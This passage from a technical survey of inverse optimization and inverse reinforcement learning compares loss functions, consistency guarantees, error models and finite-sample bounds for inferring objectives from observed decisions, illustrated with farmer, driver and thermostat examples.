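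Imperfect demonstrators offer another source of variation, if the observer knows how imperfect they are. Kim and colleagues assume that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value by no more than a stated amount. Each of these bounds defines a set of rewards, and Kim and colleagues take the intersection of the sets. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the intersection. They show that it shrinks if the new demonstrator's stated shortfall is less than the share of time it spends on previously unseen state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends a tenth of its time on other pairs, the condition holds if its stated shortfall is below 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards sum to 1.

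They tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes. In another test, they trained a small language model on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one about 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance.

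These gains depend on the stated bounds, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Suppose a neighbour with the farmer's values and the same limits on water and labour plants 7/3 hectares of wheat and no beans. The neighbour loses 1 − (4/3)θ₁ compared with the best plan. An observer who believes this loss is at most 0.2 concludes that θ₁ is at least 0.6, which narrows the range from [1/2, 3/4] to [0.6, 0.75] without any change in the constraints. But if the neighbour actually lost 0.3, the true θ₁ is 0.525. The observer has excluded this value, sees no contradiction in the data, and wrongly predicts that the farmer will plant wheat rather than beans in the third field.

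## Measuring fit when no objective explains the data exactly

The farmer with limited water and labour plants 2 hectares of wheat and 1 of beans, but a surveyor records 1.9 and 0.9. At the recorded point, 0.3 units of water and 0.4 units of labour are left over and both crop areas are positive, so no constraint binds. The only objective that explains the record exactly is θ = 0, so an error of a tenth of a hectare per crop leaves the observer with no information about the farmer's preferences.

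The same problem can arise with demonstrations in a Markov decision process. A reward explains a demonstrator exactly only if the loss g(s, a) is zero for every action the demonstrator uses. If the demonstrator tries every action in every state at least once, even by accident, the only rewards that explain the demonstrator exactly are those that make all policies equally good.

When no objective explains every decision exactly, researchers look for one that minimizes a total loss. If an objective does explain every decision, the common losses agree because they are all zero at that objective. Otherwise, minimizing different losses can lead to different objectives, and more data may not remove the disagreement.

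### Four losses

Ideally, the observer would minimize the difference between the candidate objective and the true one. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call this difference the identifiability loss, but computing it requires knowing the true objective. The observer can compute the four losses below from only the decisions and the constraints. F is the cost under the candidate θ (for the farmer, the negative of the crops' value), and x̂ is the observed decision.

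| Loss | Definition | Minimizing it |
|---|---|---|
| KKT | Smallest violation of the optimality conditions at x̂, over all nonnegative multipliers | Convex if F is linear in θ |
| First-order | Largest value of ∇F(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − y) over feasible y | Convex if F is linear in θ |
| Suboptimality | F(x̂) minus the lowest feasible cost | Convex if F is linear in θ |
| Predictability | Squared distance from x̂ to the nearest decision that is optimal under θ | NP-hard in general |

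The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend dual feasibility and complementary slackness from linear programs to curved objectives, with slopes in place of fixed coefficients. For the farmer at θ₁ = 0.6, multipliers of 0.12 for water and 0.16 for labour balance the objective exactly. However, both constraints have slack at the recorded point, so both multipliers should be zero. Multiplying each by its constraint's slack gives violations of 0.036 for water and 0.064 for labour, or 0.1 in total.

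The suboptimality loss is also 0.1, because the best plan is worth 1.6 and the recorded one 1.5. The first-order loss is the most the cost could fall in moving from x̂ to another feasible decision if its slope stayed the same as at x̂. A linear cost has a constant slope, so for linear objectives this loss always equals the suboptimality loss. The predictability loss is 0.02, the squared distance from (1.9, 0.9) to (2, 1).

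With weights that sum to 1, the suboptimality loss is 0.1 for every θ₁ from 1/3 to 3/4 and higher outside that range. Minimizing it recovers the range that the true planting gave, but only by luck. If the observer scales θ to length 1 instead, the loss is smallest at the edge of the range, θ₁ = 3/4. The choice of scale can change the answer when the data are noisy, but it made no difference with exact data because an objective that explains the data has zero loss on any scale.

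The predictability loss jumps as θ₁ changes. It is 4.82 when θ₁ is below 1/3, where the model predicts only beans, 0.02 between 1/3 and 3/4, and 1.00 above 3/4, where the model predicts only wheat. At exactly 3/4, every plan on the line between (2, 1) and (7/3, 0) is optimal. The loss is measured from the nearest of these plans, so it drops to 0.016. This objective has the lowest loss only because it predicts many plans instead of one.

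### When a small loss means a good prediction

The predictability loss measures what a forecaster cares about, but it is the hardest to minimize. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove a relation between the losses that shows when the easier ones can replace it. For any convex, differentiable cost and any feasible observed decision,

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × predictability loss.

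The number γ measures the least curvature of the cost. It is the largest number for which

F(y) ≥ F(x) + ∇F(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (γ/2)‖y − x‖²

holds for all feasible x and y. If the cost curves upwards everywhere, a decision far from the optimum must also be much more costly than the optimum. A small suboptimality loss then guarantees that the prediction is close to the observed decision.

A linear cost has no curvature, so γ = 0 and the second inequality guarantees only that the suboptimality loss is not negative. Suppose the surveyor records the farmer's planting correctly as (2, 1), and the observer considers θ₁ = 0.751. The suboptimality loss is only 0.0013, yet this objective predicts that the farmer will plant no beans, and the predictability loss is 1.11. A smaller positive suboptimality loss wouldn't rule out this kind of mistake.

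### Risk consistency and estimation consistency

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, studied what happens to the estimate under these losses as the number of observations grows. They consider a person who faces the same type of problem in varying circumstances u, such as the weather, and an observer who sees both u and a noisy record y of each decision. Let Q(θ) be the expected predictability loss of θ over all circumstances and noise.

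An estimator is risk consistent if its Q converges to the lowest value that any θ in the family achieves, whether or not the family contains the true objective. It is estimation consistent if the estimate converges to the true parameter, θ₀, which only makes sense if the family contains the true objective and the data can identify it.

Aswani and colleagues state the second requirement as an identifiability condition with three parts. First, each record must equal an optimal decision under θ₀ plus noise with mean zero and finite variance that is independent of both the circumstances and the decision. Second, every other θ must give a different prediction from θ₀ in some set of circumstances that has positive probability. Third, for each θ, circumstances in which several decisions tie for best must have probability zero.

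The farmer's first year fails the second part, because every θ₁ strictly between 1/3 and 3/4 predicts the same planting. Aswani and colleagues give a simpler example. A person wants x to be as close as possible to a target θ between 0 and 2, but x can't exceed 1. If the observer sees x = 1, the target could be anywhere from 1 to 2. If the target is instead θ + u, and u is sometimes −1 or lower, then the target is sometimes within the limit. The person then chooses x = θ + u, and the observer can work out θ. The third part of the condition excludes objectives like θ₁ = 3/4 that fit well by predicting too little.

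The first part is the hardest to satisfy in reward learning. It rules out a habitual detour, since a habit doesn't average out to zero. It also rules out any recording error in a choice between two options. Suppose a driver sometimes takes route 0 and sometimes route 1. The error can only be 0 or +1 when the true route is 0, and 0 or −1 when it is 1, so an error that is independent of the true route must always be 0. The condition suits measurements such as hectares and temperatures much better than clicks, turns or preferred answers.

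When the condition holds, the predictability loss works because the noise adds the same amount to it for every θ. The expected squared distance between the record and the prediction is the squared distance between the true decision and the prediction, plus the variance of the noise, so the noise doesn't move the minimum away from θ₀.

Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the average predictability loss is estimation consistent under this condition, provided the forward problem is convex and some conditions keep the feasible sets and parameters bounded. They prove risk consistency without the identifiability condition, but they assume a strictly convex objective, which always has a single best decision. For other objectives, including linear ones, they prove a weaker result about predictions that may fall short of optimal by a small fixed amount.

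The true parameter usually gives the best predictions, so estimation consistency generally implies risk consistency. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, shows how estimates can converge to the true parameter and still give incorrect predictions. Suppose a model predicts 1 when θ is positive, −1 when it is negative, and anything in between when it is zero. If the true θ is 0 and the estimates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimates converge to the truth, but each predicts exactly 1.

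### Why two methods converge to the wrong value

Keshavarz and colleagues proposed the KKT loss in 2011, and Bertsimas and colleagues published the first-order loss in 2015. Aswani and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that neither method is consistent in either sense.

A person chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimize x² − (θ + u)x. The best choice is (θ + u)/2, or 10 if that value exceeds 10. The true θ is 10, and u is 0 half the time and 20 the other half, so the person chooses 5 or 10 equally often. Each choice is recorded as 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, so the observer sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often.

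In the records of 9 and 11, the person is at the limit. Every θ from 0 to 10 predicts a choice of 10 for these records, so each has a predictability loss of 1. The observer learns θ from the other two records, and the minimum loss is at the true value of 10.

The first-order loss of the record 9 is θ + 2, because a person with a higher θ gives up more by stopping short of the limit. The record 11 is beyond the limit, and the method doesn't penalize it for any θ above 2. The two errors therefore don't cancel, and lowering θ can reduce the total loss. The estimate that minimizes the average squared loss converges to 9.84.

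The KKT loss does worse. At the true optimum, the multiplier on the limit equals θ, since a person with a higher θ gains more from relaxing it. Noise makes the limit appear to have slack of 1 in one direction or the other, and the loss penalizes a multiplier on a constraint with slack. Both records therefore pull the estimate toward a low θ, and it converges to 6.59. The absolute suboptimality loss has the same problem. The two records contribute θ + 1 and θ − 1, and the total is smallest at θ = 8.

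The same data also show the ordering of the losses. At θ = 10, the record 9 has a first-order loss of 12, a suboptimality loss of 11 and a predictability loss of 1. The record 4 is just as far from the true decision, but its suboptimality loss is only 1. The suboptimality loss measures the effect on cost, and although the noise moves every decision by the same distance, it changes the cost much more where the limit keeps the person from an ideal choice.

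### The cost of consistency

Minimizing the predictability loss is NP-hard, even when each forward problem is trivial. Aswani and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person's best decision in situation (i, j, k) is the product of three unknown numbers, aᵢ × bⱼ × cₖ. If the numbers are known, predicting a decision takes two multiplications. Finding the numbers that best fit a table of noisy decisions means finding the best rank-one approximation of a three-way table, which is known to be NP-hard. Without noise, inverse optimization of this general kind takes polynomial time.

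They offer two algorithms. The first computes the loss at each point on a grid of parameter values. It keeps the consistency guarantees if the grid is fine enough, but a grid with 100 values per parameter has a million points for three parameters and 10²⁰ for ten, so they recommend it for at most four or five parameters.

The second algorithm averages the decisions made in similar circumstances to remove most of the noise, then minimizes the suboptimality of the averages. It runs in polynomial time, but requires known constraints and a strictly convex objective that is linear in θ. Its consistency proof also assumes the identifiability condition, and therefore a correct model. Only the first algorithm, which is slower, has a guarantee that holds when the model is wrong.

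### Experiments with right and wrong models

Aswani and colleagues compared their algorithms with the two older methods on synthetic data and on records from an air-conditioning system. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. Lower values are better in every row, but the rows measure different things.

| Test and measure | Observations | Aswani and colleagues | KKT | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
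| Right model, linear objective: error in θ | 10 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
| | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| Wrong quadratic objective: prediction error beyond noise | 10 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Decisions from a square-root rule: prediction error beyond noise | 10 | 0.418 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| | 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.521 | 0.260 |
| Air conditioning: prediction error | 10 | 1.366 | 2.244 | 2.298 |
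| | 1,000 | 1.309 | 2.220 | 2.214 |

In the first test, the person always chooses one end of an interval, and the older methods hardly improve with a hundred times more data. In the second test, the true cost is 1.5x² − (1 + u)x, while the observer fits x² − (θ + u)x. The KKT method predicts better than the consistent one with both 10 and 50 observations. Consistency only describes what happens with enough data, so an observer with little data may do better with a biased method. In the third test, the decisions have ten parts and follow the square root of the circumstances, up to a cap, while the observer fits a quadratic cost. The KKT method's predictions get worse with more data.

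The air-conditioning data came from one thermostat in a building on the Berkeley campus, where occupants could change the setting through a web application. The model assumes that they choose a setting x between 70 and 76 °F to minimize

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²,

where u is the outdoor temperature. The first term stands for saving energy and the second for comfort. Aswani and colleagues estimated the two parameters from up to 1,000 records and tested the predictions on another 14,500. With only 10 records, their method predicted better than either older method did with 1,000. Its typical error, the square root of the figure in the table, was about 1.1 °F, against 1.5 °F for the others.

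This is good evidence about prediction, but it is weak evidence about whether θ₁ is the true rate at which the occupants trade comfort for energy, because nobody measured that rate independently. The prediction error also stopped falling almost immediately. The remaining error could come from noise, a wrong formula or several people with different tastes sharing one thermostat, and the predictability loss can't distinguish between these causes.

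The second test shows what a risk-consistent estimator produces when the model is wrong. The true decision-maker's choice rises by 1/3 for every unit increase in u until it reaches the upper limit of 1. Every objective in the observer's family implies a rise of 1/2, so no θ is right. When u is spread evenly from 0 to 5, as in the experiment, θ = 0.4 gives the best predictions, but if u ranged only from 0 to 1, θ = 0.5 would. The same decision-maker with the same objective would therefore appear to have different preferences depending on which values of u the observer sampled.

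### Where the errors enter

Choosing a loss implies an assumption about where the errors come from. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) makes that assumption explicit with two models of how the data arise.

Under decision-space error, the person solves the problem correctly, but something such as measurement error then disturbs the decision. The recorded decision can fall anywhere, including outside the feasible set. This model matches losses based on distance, such as the predictability loss. Under objective-space error, the person optimizes exactly, but each time with a slightly different θ drawn from a distribution around the true one. This model matches the suboptimality loss.

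For the farmer, the record (1.9, 0.9) is possible under decision-space error but not under objective-space error, because no plan with slack in every constraint is optimal for a nonzero linear objective. A record of (7/3, 0), all wheat, is possible under both. Objective-space error would mean that the farmer valued wheat unusually highly that year, while under decision-space error the farmer may have planted a full hectare of beans that the surveyor missed.

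Boltzmann rationality also fits the objective-space description if the disturbance applies to each option's reward. The choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann if a person adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's reward and picks the option with the highest total. A Gumbel distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. An analyst who uses this model assumes that people optimize perfectly for a goal that fluctuates, or at least behave as if they did.

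Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi use each error model to compute a posterior distribution, the probability of each θ given the data. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter if the circumstances vary enough to distinguish it from every other value, different decisions lead to different distributions of records, and the prior doesn't exclude the true value. The proof also assumes that the data come from the chosen error model.

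In simulations with 20 unknown weights and linear constraints, the 95 per cent credible regions, which should contain the true weights 95 per cent of the time, did so in 93 to 99 per cent of the 100 repetitions run for each setting. With low decision-space noise, the typical angle between the posterior's draws and its mean direction fell from 43 degrees with 50 observations to 3 degrees with 1,000. The largest case took nearly 23 hours to compute, compared with 11 minutes for the objective-space method, which solves its optimization problems once at the start instead of at every step.

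These figures come from tests in which the method's error model matched the one that generated the data. They show that the computation works, but not that the regions are reliable when the observer has picked the wrong model. With a wrong model, the posterior generally still narrows around whichever parameter brings the assumed distribution closest to the data, so the observer would become more certain of a wrong answer as data accumulate.

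Both kinds of error can occur together, as when a person settles for a roughly optimal decision and the observer measures it imprecisely. Aswani shows that earlier estimators are also inconsistent in this case, and proposes one that estimates both the parameters and the amount of suboptimality and is consistent under mild conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a bounded rationality loss, a version of the suboptimality loss for people who accept decisions within a fixed amount δ of the best. The observer must know δ to use this method.

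### A measure of goodness of fit

The minimum loss is hard to interpret by itself, because its size depends on units and on the scale of θ. In regression, analysts use R², which compares a model's errors with those of a simple baseline. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit*, developed a counterpart for linear programs, the coefficient of complementarity:

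ρ = 1 − (error of the best objective) / (average error of the baseline objectives).

Each baseline objective is perpendicular to the boundary of one constraint, as if the decision-maker cared only about reaching that limit. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends the coefficient to several decisions by adding up their errors.

For the record (1.9, 0.9), the four baselines have suboptimality losses of 0.1 for water, 0.1 for labour, 1.9 for the lower limit on wheat and 0.9 for the lower limit on beans. Their average is 0.75 and the best objective has a loss of 0.1, so ρ is 0.87. The correct record (2, 1) would give a ρ of 1, and a planting of 1 hectare each would give 0.57. A low ρ can also be a sign of decisions that conflict with one another. If the farmer plants only beans one year and only wheat the next, under the same limits, each year's planting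 fits some objective perfectly, but no single objective fits both, and ρ for the two years is 0.64.

A low value therefore indicates that a fixed linear objective with these constraints describes the farmer's choices poorly. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be noise, a missing constraint, a curved objective or changing preferences. A high value can occur even when the planting reveals nothing about the farmer's values. For example, ρ is 1 if a contract forces the farmer to plant exactly (2, 1). ρ also depends on which constraints are listed. Adding a limit of 20 hectares in total, which could never bind, would raise ρ for (1.9, 0.9) from 0.87 to 0.96, so the observer has to remove such limits before calculating ρ.

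### The same losses in inverse reinforcement learning

Many maximum-margin methods for inverse reinforcement learning use a form of the suboptimality loss. In their review, Chan and colleagues describe methods that compare the value of the best policy under a candidate reward with the average discounted reward in the demonstrations. The shortfall is the suboptimality loss of the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so γ is zero. A reward that makes the demonstrator almost optimal can therefore have a best policy that behaves completely differently from the demonstrator.

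Choosing a reward with wide margins reduces this risk. The margin in a state is the difference in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one. Ng and Russell's method maximizes the sum of the margins over all states, minus a penalty proportional to the size of the rewards, which favours simpler rewards with small values. Multiplying every reward by the same number scales the margins and the penalty alike, so the rewards need a separate limit. A reward with wide margins tends to be far from the edges of the cone, where a small change in θ would alter the prediction. The sum can still be large when the margin in one state is narrow, if the margins in other states are wide.

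Maximum entropy methods restore the missing curvature. Consider a single choice, and treat the decision as a set of probabilities p over the options. A person who maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of p chooses with Boltzmann probabilities p_θ. If the observer sees frequencies p̂, their suboptimality loss under this objective is

(1/β) × Σ p̂ log(p̂ / p_θ),

where the sum runs over the options. Only the p_θ term depends on θ, so minimizing this loss is the same as choosing the θ that makes the observed choices most likely. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the same principle to whole sequences of actions.

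The entropy term gives the objective a γ of at least 1/β. The squared distance between the observed and predicted frequencies is therefore at most 2β times the loss, so a small loss guarantees a good prediction. This guarantee weakens as β grows and the person comes closer to optimizing exactly, and at infinite β the problem is linear again. Maximum entropy methods therefore avoid the prediction problem of a linear suboptimality loss if the observer wants to predict frequencies rather than individual choices.

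### Best available predictions and true goals

Of the two kinds of consistency, only risk consistency is realistic for inferring people's goals. Estimation consistency requires the correct family of objectives, the correct constraints and errors that average out, but people make systematic errors too. Risk consistency can hold even when the family is wrong. With enough data and a method that minimizes the predictability loss, a developer can expect the best predictions the family allows, at least for a strictly convex objective with few parameters. A large neural network has far too many parameters for a grid search, so its developers have no such assurance that training has found the minimum.

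Even the full guarantee covers only the circumstances in the data, and it concerns what people do, which may differ from what they want. For example, the driver whose true w is 1.5 dreads a junction on the town road. If most of the recorded trips offer a route through that junction, the best predictions may come from a w of about 0.9. A navigation system that uses this value will predict those trips well. In another town, the driver can choose between 20 minutes over 30 km and 32 minutes over 20 km, with no dreaded junction on either road. At w = 0.9 the costs are 47 and 50, so the system recommends the longer, faster road. At the driver's true w of 1.5 the costs are 65 and 62, so the other road is better for the driver.

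## Guarantees about decisions not yet seen

A consistency theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data. An observer with 200 trips or ten seasons of planting needs a bound on how badly the fitted objective can perform on the next decisions. Researchers have proved such bounds for data that arrive all at once and for decisions that arrive one by one. Some bounds hold even when no objective in the family is right, but others no longer apply once the data include a single contradictory record.

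### A certificate computed from the data

An objective that minimizes the average loss over a small sample may fit chance features of that sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore minimize the average loss under the worst distribution of situations and decisions close to the sample, an approach called distributionally robust optimization.

They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the possible pairs of situation and decision, the order-1 distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution that puts all its weight on feasible decisions and is within ε of the distribution of the records.

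Suppose the only record of the farmer's planting is (1.9, 0.9) and the candidate objective is θ₁ = 0.6, which has a suboptimality loss of 0.1. The limits on water and labour stay fixed, and the distance between two plantings is the larger of the changes in wheat and beans. A ball of radius 0.1 then includes the distribution in which the farmer always plants (1.8, 0.8), with a loss of 0.2. It also includes the one in which the farmer plants (1.9, 0.9) half the time and (1.7, 0.7) the other half, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3. The weights sum to 1, so changing each crop by at most r hectares changes the planting's value by at most r. No distribution in the ball therefore has an average loss above 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

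This worst-case average, 0.2, is the certificate. If the ball contains the true distribution of future decisions with 95 per cent probability, then the expected loss on those decisions is no higher than the certificate with at least that probability. The same reasoning works if the observer cares about the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases instead of the overall average.

The remaining question is how large the ball must be. For the order-1 distance, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that with enough records a sufficient radius is

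ε = ε₀ + (log(c₁/q) / (c₂N))^(1/(m+n)).

Here N is the number of records, q is the accepted probability of failure, and m and n are the dimensions of the situation and the decision (how many numbers describe each), with m + n at least 3. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on these dimensions and on how often extreme values occur. The first term, ε₀, covers measurement error, and the second covers sampling error. Only the second shrinks as N grows.

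The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, that extreme values are very rare, and that the observer's feasible set includes every decision the person might make. It also assumes that the observer knows ε₀, an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the records and the distribution of the true decisions.

This is a much weaker assumption about the noise than the one Aswani and colleagues make for estimation consistency, because the errors don't have to average out. If the town road is coded as 0 and the motorway as 1, and the mapping software assigns 5 per cent of trips to the wrong road, the distance is at most 0.05, even if every error favours the motorway. But the observer can't learn ε₀ from the records. If the true error rate is 15 per cent and the observer has assumed 5, the ball may not contain the true distribution. The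 certificate may then be too low, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

The theorem is one of the few finite-sample results that don't require realizability, so it holds even if the family doesn't contain the true objective. The certificate bounds the loss of whichever objective the observer has chosen, and a family that fits badly produces a high certificate. If every candidate cost has a curvature of at least some γ > 0, which excludes linear costs, then 2/γ times the certificate for the suboptimality loss bounds the predictability loss. Because the certificate only bounds a loss, a low certificate is no evidence, for any family, that the parameters describe what the person wants.

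### The cost of dimension

The exponent 1/(m+n) makes the sampling term shrink very slowly. With 4 combined dimensions, halving it takes 16 times as much data. With 20, such as 10 prices and the quantities of 10 goods, it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much.

An observer also rarely knows c₁ and c₂. In their experiments, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation instead. They fit the objective to part of the data with several radii, check which radius does best on the rest, and average the best radii over different splits. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but the theorem doesn't cover a radius chosen this way, and that radius may be far smaller than the theorem requires. Their largest tests use 10 records, a situation and decision with 100 dimensions in total, and candidate radii from 0.0001 to 0.5.

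The worst case over the ball can also be hard to compute. For linear objectives with fixed weights and the suboptimality loss, it can be reformulated exactly as a convex program. For quadratic objectives, evaluating it is NP-hard even for one candidate and one record. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues solve an approximation that never understates the worst case, so the certificate stays valid but may be higher than necessary.

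### A tolerance for imperfect choices

If a person habitually settles for a decision that is good enough, the suboptimality loss penalizes the true objective for the person's ordinary behaviour. The bounded-rationality loss ignores shortfalls up to a tolerance δ:

max{F(x̂) − (lowest feasible cost) − δ, 0}.

Tolerance makes the data less informative. In the first year, the farmer's choice to plant (2, 1) implied that θ₁ was between 1/3 and 3/4. If the observer allows a shortfall of 0.1, θ₁ can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.825.

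Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues acknowledge that an observer is unlikely to know δ. When bounded rationality is the only imperfection, the observer can estimate δ together with θ by finding the smallest δ for which some objective explains every decision, which is equivalent to minimizing the largest suboptimality loss in the data. If there is also measurement error, one badly recorded trip can determine the δ applied to all the others.

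### Tests of the robust method

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues tested these methods on simulated decision-makers and averaged the results over 100 problems. The table compares the robust method with the same kind of fit at a radius of zero, which ignores sampling error. Lower values are better, and the scale differs between tests.

| Test | Loss on new decisions | Radius zero | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
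| Noisy records, 20 dimensions | Suboptimality | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| | Predictability | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Noisy records, 100 dimensions | Suboptimality | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| | Predictability | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Imperfect choices, 100 dimensions | Suboptimality | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| | Predictability | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| True objective outside the family | Suboptimality | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| | Predictability | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the first two tests, the observer learns from noisy decisions and then predicts exact ones. The robust method improves the suboptimality loss in both, but its advantage in prediction disappears in the larger problem. In a separate comparison in 20 dimensions, the robust method predicts better than the method that minimizes the predictability loss directly, which finds no solution within its computing limit when there are more than 10 records. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that robustness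 may help more than using the correct loss.

In the test with imperfect choices, the observer knows δ and has to predict the imperfect decisions themselves. The robust method, using the bounded-rationality loss, does slightly worse at prediction, and this held for nearly all the problem sizes tested. This is probably because the loss does not penalize any decision within the tolerance, so it does little to identify which one the person will make.

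In the last test, a shopper's true utility is a sum of square roots, and the observer fits a quadratic. Robustness lowers the suboptimality and predictability losses a little, but it can't correct the wrong functional form. It makes the largest difference in another test, where measurement error pushes some records outside the feasible set. Such a record can score better than any feasible decision, which makes its suboptimality loss negative. With a radius of zero, the losses on new decisions are unbounded, while the robust method's are 0.04 for suboptimality and 0.24 for predictability.

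These results support the Wasserstein ball as protection against overfitting. They are not a test of the certificate, because cross-validation chose the radius.

### Sample sizes when the model is right

An observer who can assume exact optimality, perfect records and a correct family gets a much better rate. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study an objective that is a weighted sum of features with d unknown weights, and an observer who sees T decisions in situations drawn independently from one distribution. The observer picks, by a fixed convex criterion, one of the objectives that explain all T decisions. With probability at least 1 − q, the chance that this objective fails to explain the next decision is at most

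(2/T) × (d + log(1/q)),

provided T is greater than 2(d + log(1/q)). With 20 weights and q = 0.05, about 4,600 decisions bring this chance down to 1 per cent, and twice as many bring it down to half a per cent. The bound depends on the number of weights and not on the number of dimensions of the situation or the decision.

The proof treats each decision as a random constraint on the weights. A simpler argument shows where d/T comes from. Take T + 1 trips by the driver and set one aside at random. Suppose the observer chooses the smallest w that explains the other T trips. The trip set aside contradicts this w only if including it would have changed the choice. With one unknown weight, at most one trip can determine the smallest w, so the chance that it was the one set aside is at most 1/(T + 1). With d weights, at most d trips determine w, so the chance is at most d/(T + 1).

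An objective can explain past decisions without predicting new ones. Fatemi and colleagues give an example in which an expert choosing from a square always picks a point on the right-hand edge, at the top in some situations and at the bottom in others. An objective that values only horizontal position explains every choice, because all points on that edge are equally good under it, but it can't predict whether the expert will choose the top or the bottom. Picking the parameter nearest to a prior guess often has the same weakness.

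To rule out ties, Fatemi and colleagues use the incenter of the set of explanations. Under additional conditions that make the predicted action unique, they prove that the chance of predicting the wrong action also falls at a rate of d/T. They also prove that this rate is the best possible for the class of estimators they study, which always explain all the data, because on some problems every estimator in the class has an error of at least order d/T.

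The theorem doesn't allow any noise in the data. With a record like the surveyor's (1.9, 0.9), the observer's rule has no objective to choose from, and the theorem no longer applies. However, the argument with the trip set aside doesn't need the true objective, only some objective in the family that explains every decision. If a wrong model explains all the data and would continue to explain new decisions, its predictions obey the same bound, but its weights may have nothing to do with the person's goals.

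### Fast rates for inverse reinforcement learning

A similar rate holds when people choose imperfectly by a known rule. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer models the expert as maximizing reward plus α times entropy, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The observer knows the transition probabilities and α, sees T independent trajectories, and minimizes a suboptimality loss that includes the entropy term.

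The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the expert's trajectories are under the expert's own policy than under the learned one. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrink as 1/√T, while the new bound shrinks as 1/T, so a hundred times more data makes it a hundred times smaller instead of ten. If the model is right and the transitions are deterministic, the divergence is about d/(2T) when T is large, or 0.005 with d = 10 features and T = 1,000 trajectories. With random transitions it can be larger, because chance affects where the expert ends up and so adds noise to the features the observer averages.

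Unlike the bound for noiseless data, this bound still holds when the reward family is misspecified. Even the best reward in the family produces some divergence from the expert, and the theorem limits how much the estimate adds to it. If the best reward leaves a divergence of 0.3, more trajectories bring the total down towards 0.3, not zero. The estimated weights also converge at the fast rate, but to the weights that best imitate the expert in this environment, which needn't reflect what the expert cares about when the family is misspecified.

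The theorem requires that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the features must not allow potential shaping. The matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, but it applies only when the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic.

An observer who copies the expert's actions can reach the same d/T rate when d features describe the policy directly. The number of trajectories needed is therefore not a general reason to infer a reward for imitation in a fixed environment. Inferring a reward takes fewer trajectories than copying when the reward has a simpler description than the policy, and more when the policy's description is simpler.

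### Learning one decision at a time

All these results assume that situations come from a fixed distribution. In online inverse optimization, they can arrive in any order, including one chosen to mislead the learner. In round t, the learner has an estimate θₜ and recommends x̂ₜ, the feasible option that scores highest under θₜ. The learner then sees the person's actual choice xₜ and updates the estimate. Regret after T rounds, judged by the person's objective θ*, is the total value lost by following the recommendations instead of the person's own choices:

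R_T = Σₜ θ*ᵀ(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

Bärmann and colleagues showed in 2017 that a simple update keeps this regret below the order of √T. After each round, the learner moves the estimate a small step in the direction xₜ − x̂ₜ. If the driver took a longer but quicker road than the one recommended, the learner lowers the weight on distance. Standard results for this update, called online gradient descent, limit the following sum to the order of √T in any sequence of rounds:

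Σₜ (θₜ − θ*)ᵀ(x̂ₜ − xₜ) = R_T + Σₜ θₜᵀ(x̂ₜ − xₜ).

No term in the last sum is negative, because x̂ₜ is the best option under θₜ. The regret is therefore at most the left side. The average regret per round is at most of order 1/√T, so it approaches zero as T grows, even if the learner never finds θ*.

A person who chooses optimally gives the learner more information than this argument uses. In 2021, Besbes and colleagues reduced the bound to the order of d⁴ ln T, where d is the number of unknown weights, and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to the order of d ln T. With 10 weights and a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and d ln T is 138. After only 1,000 rounds, √T is 32 and d ln T is 69, so the d ln T bound is smaller only in long sequences.

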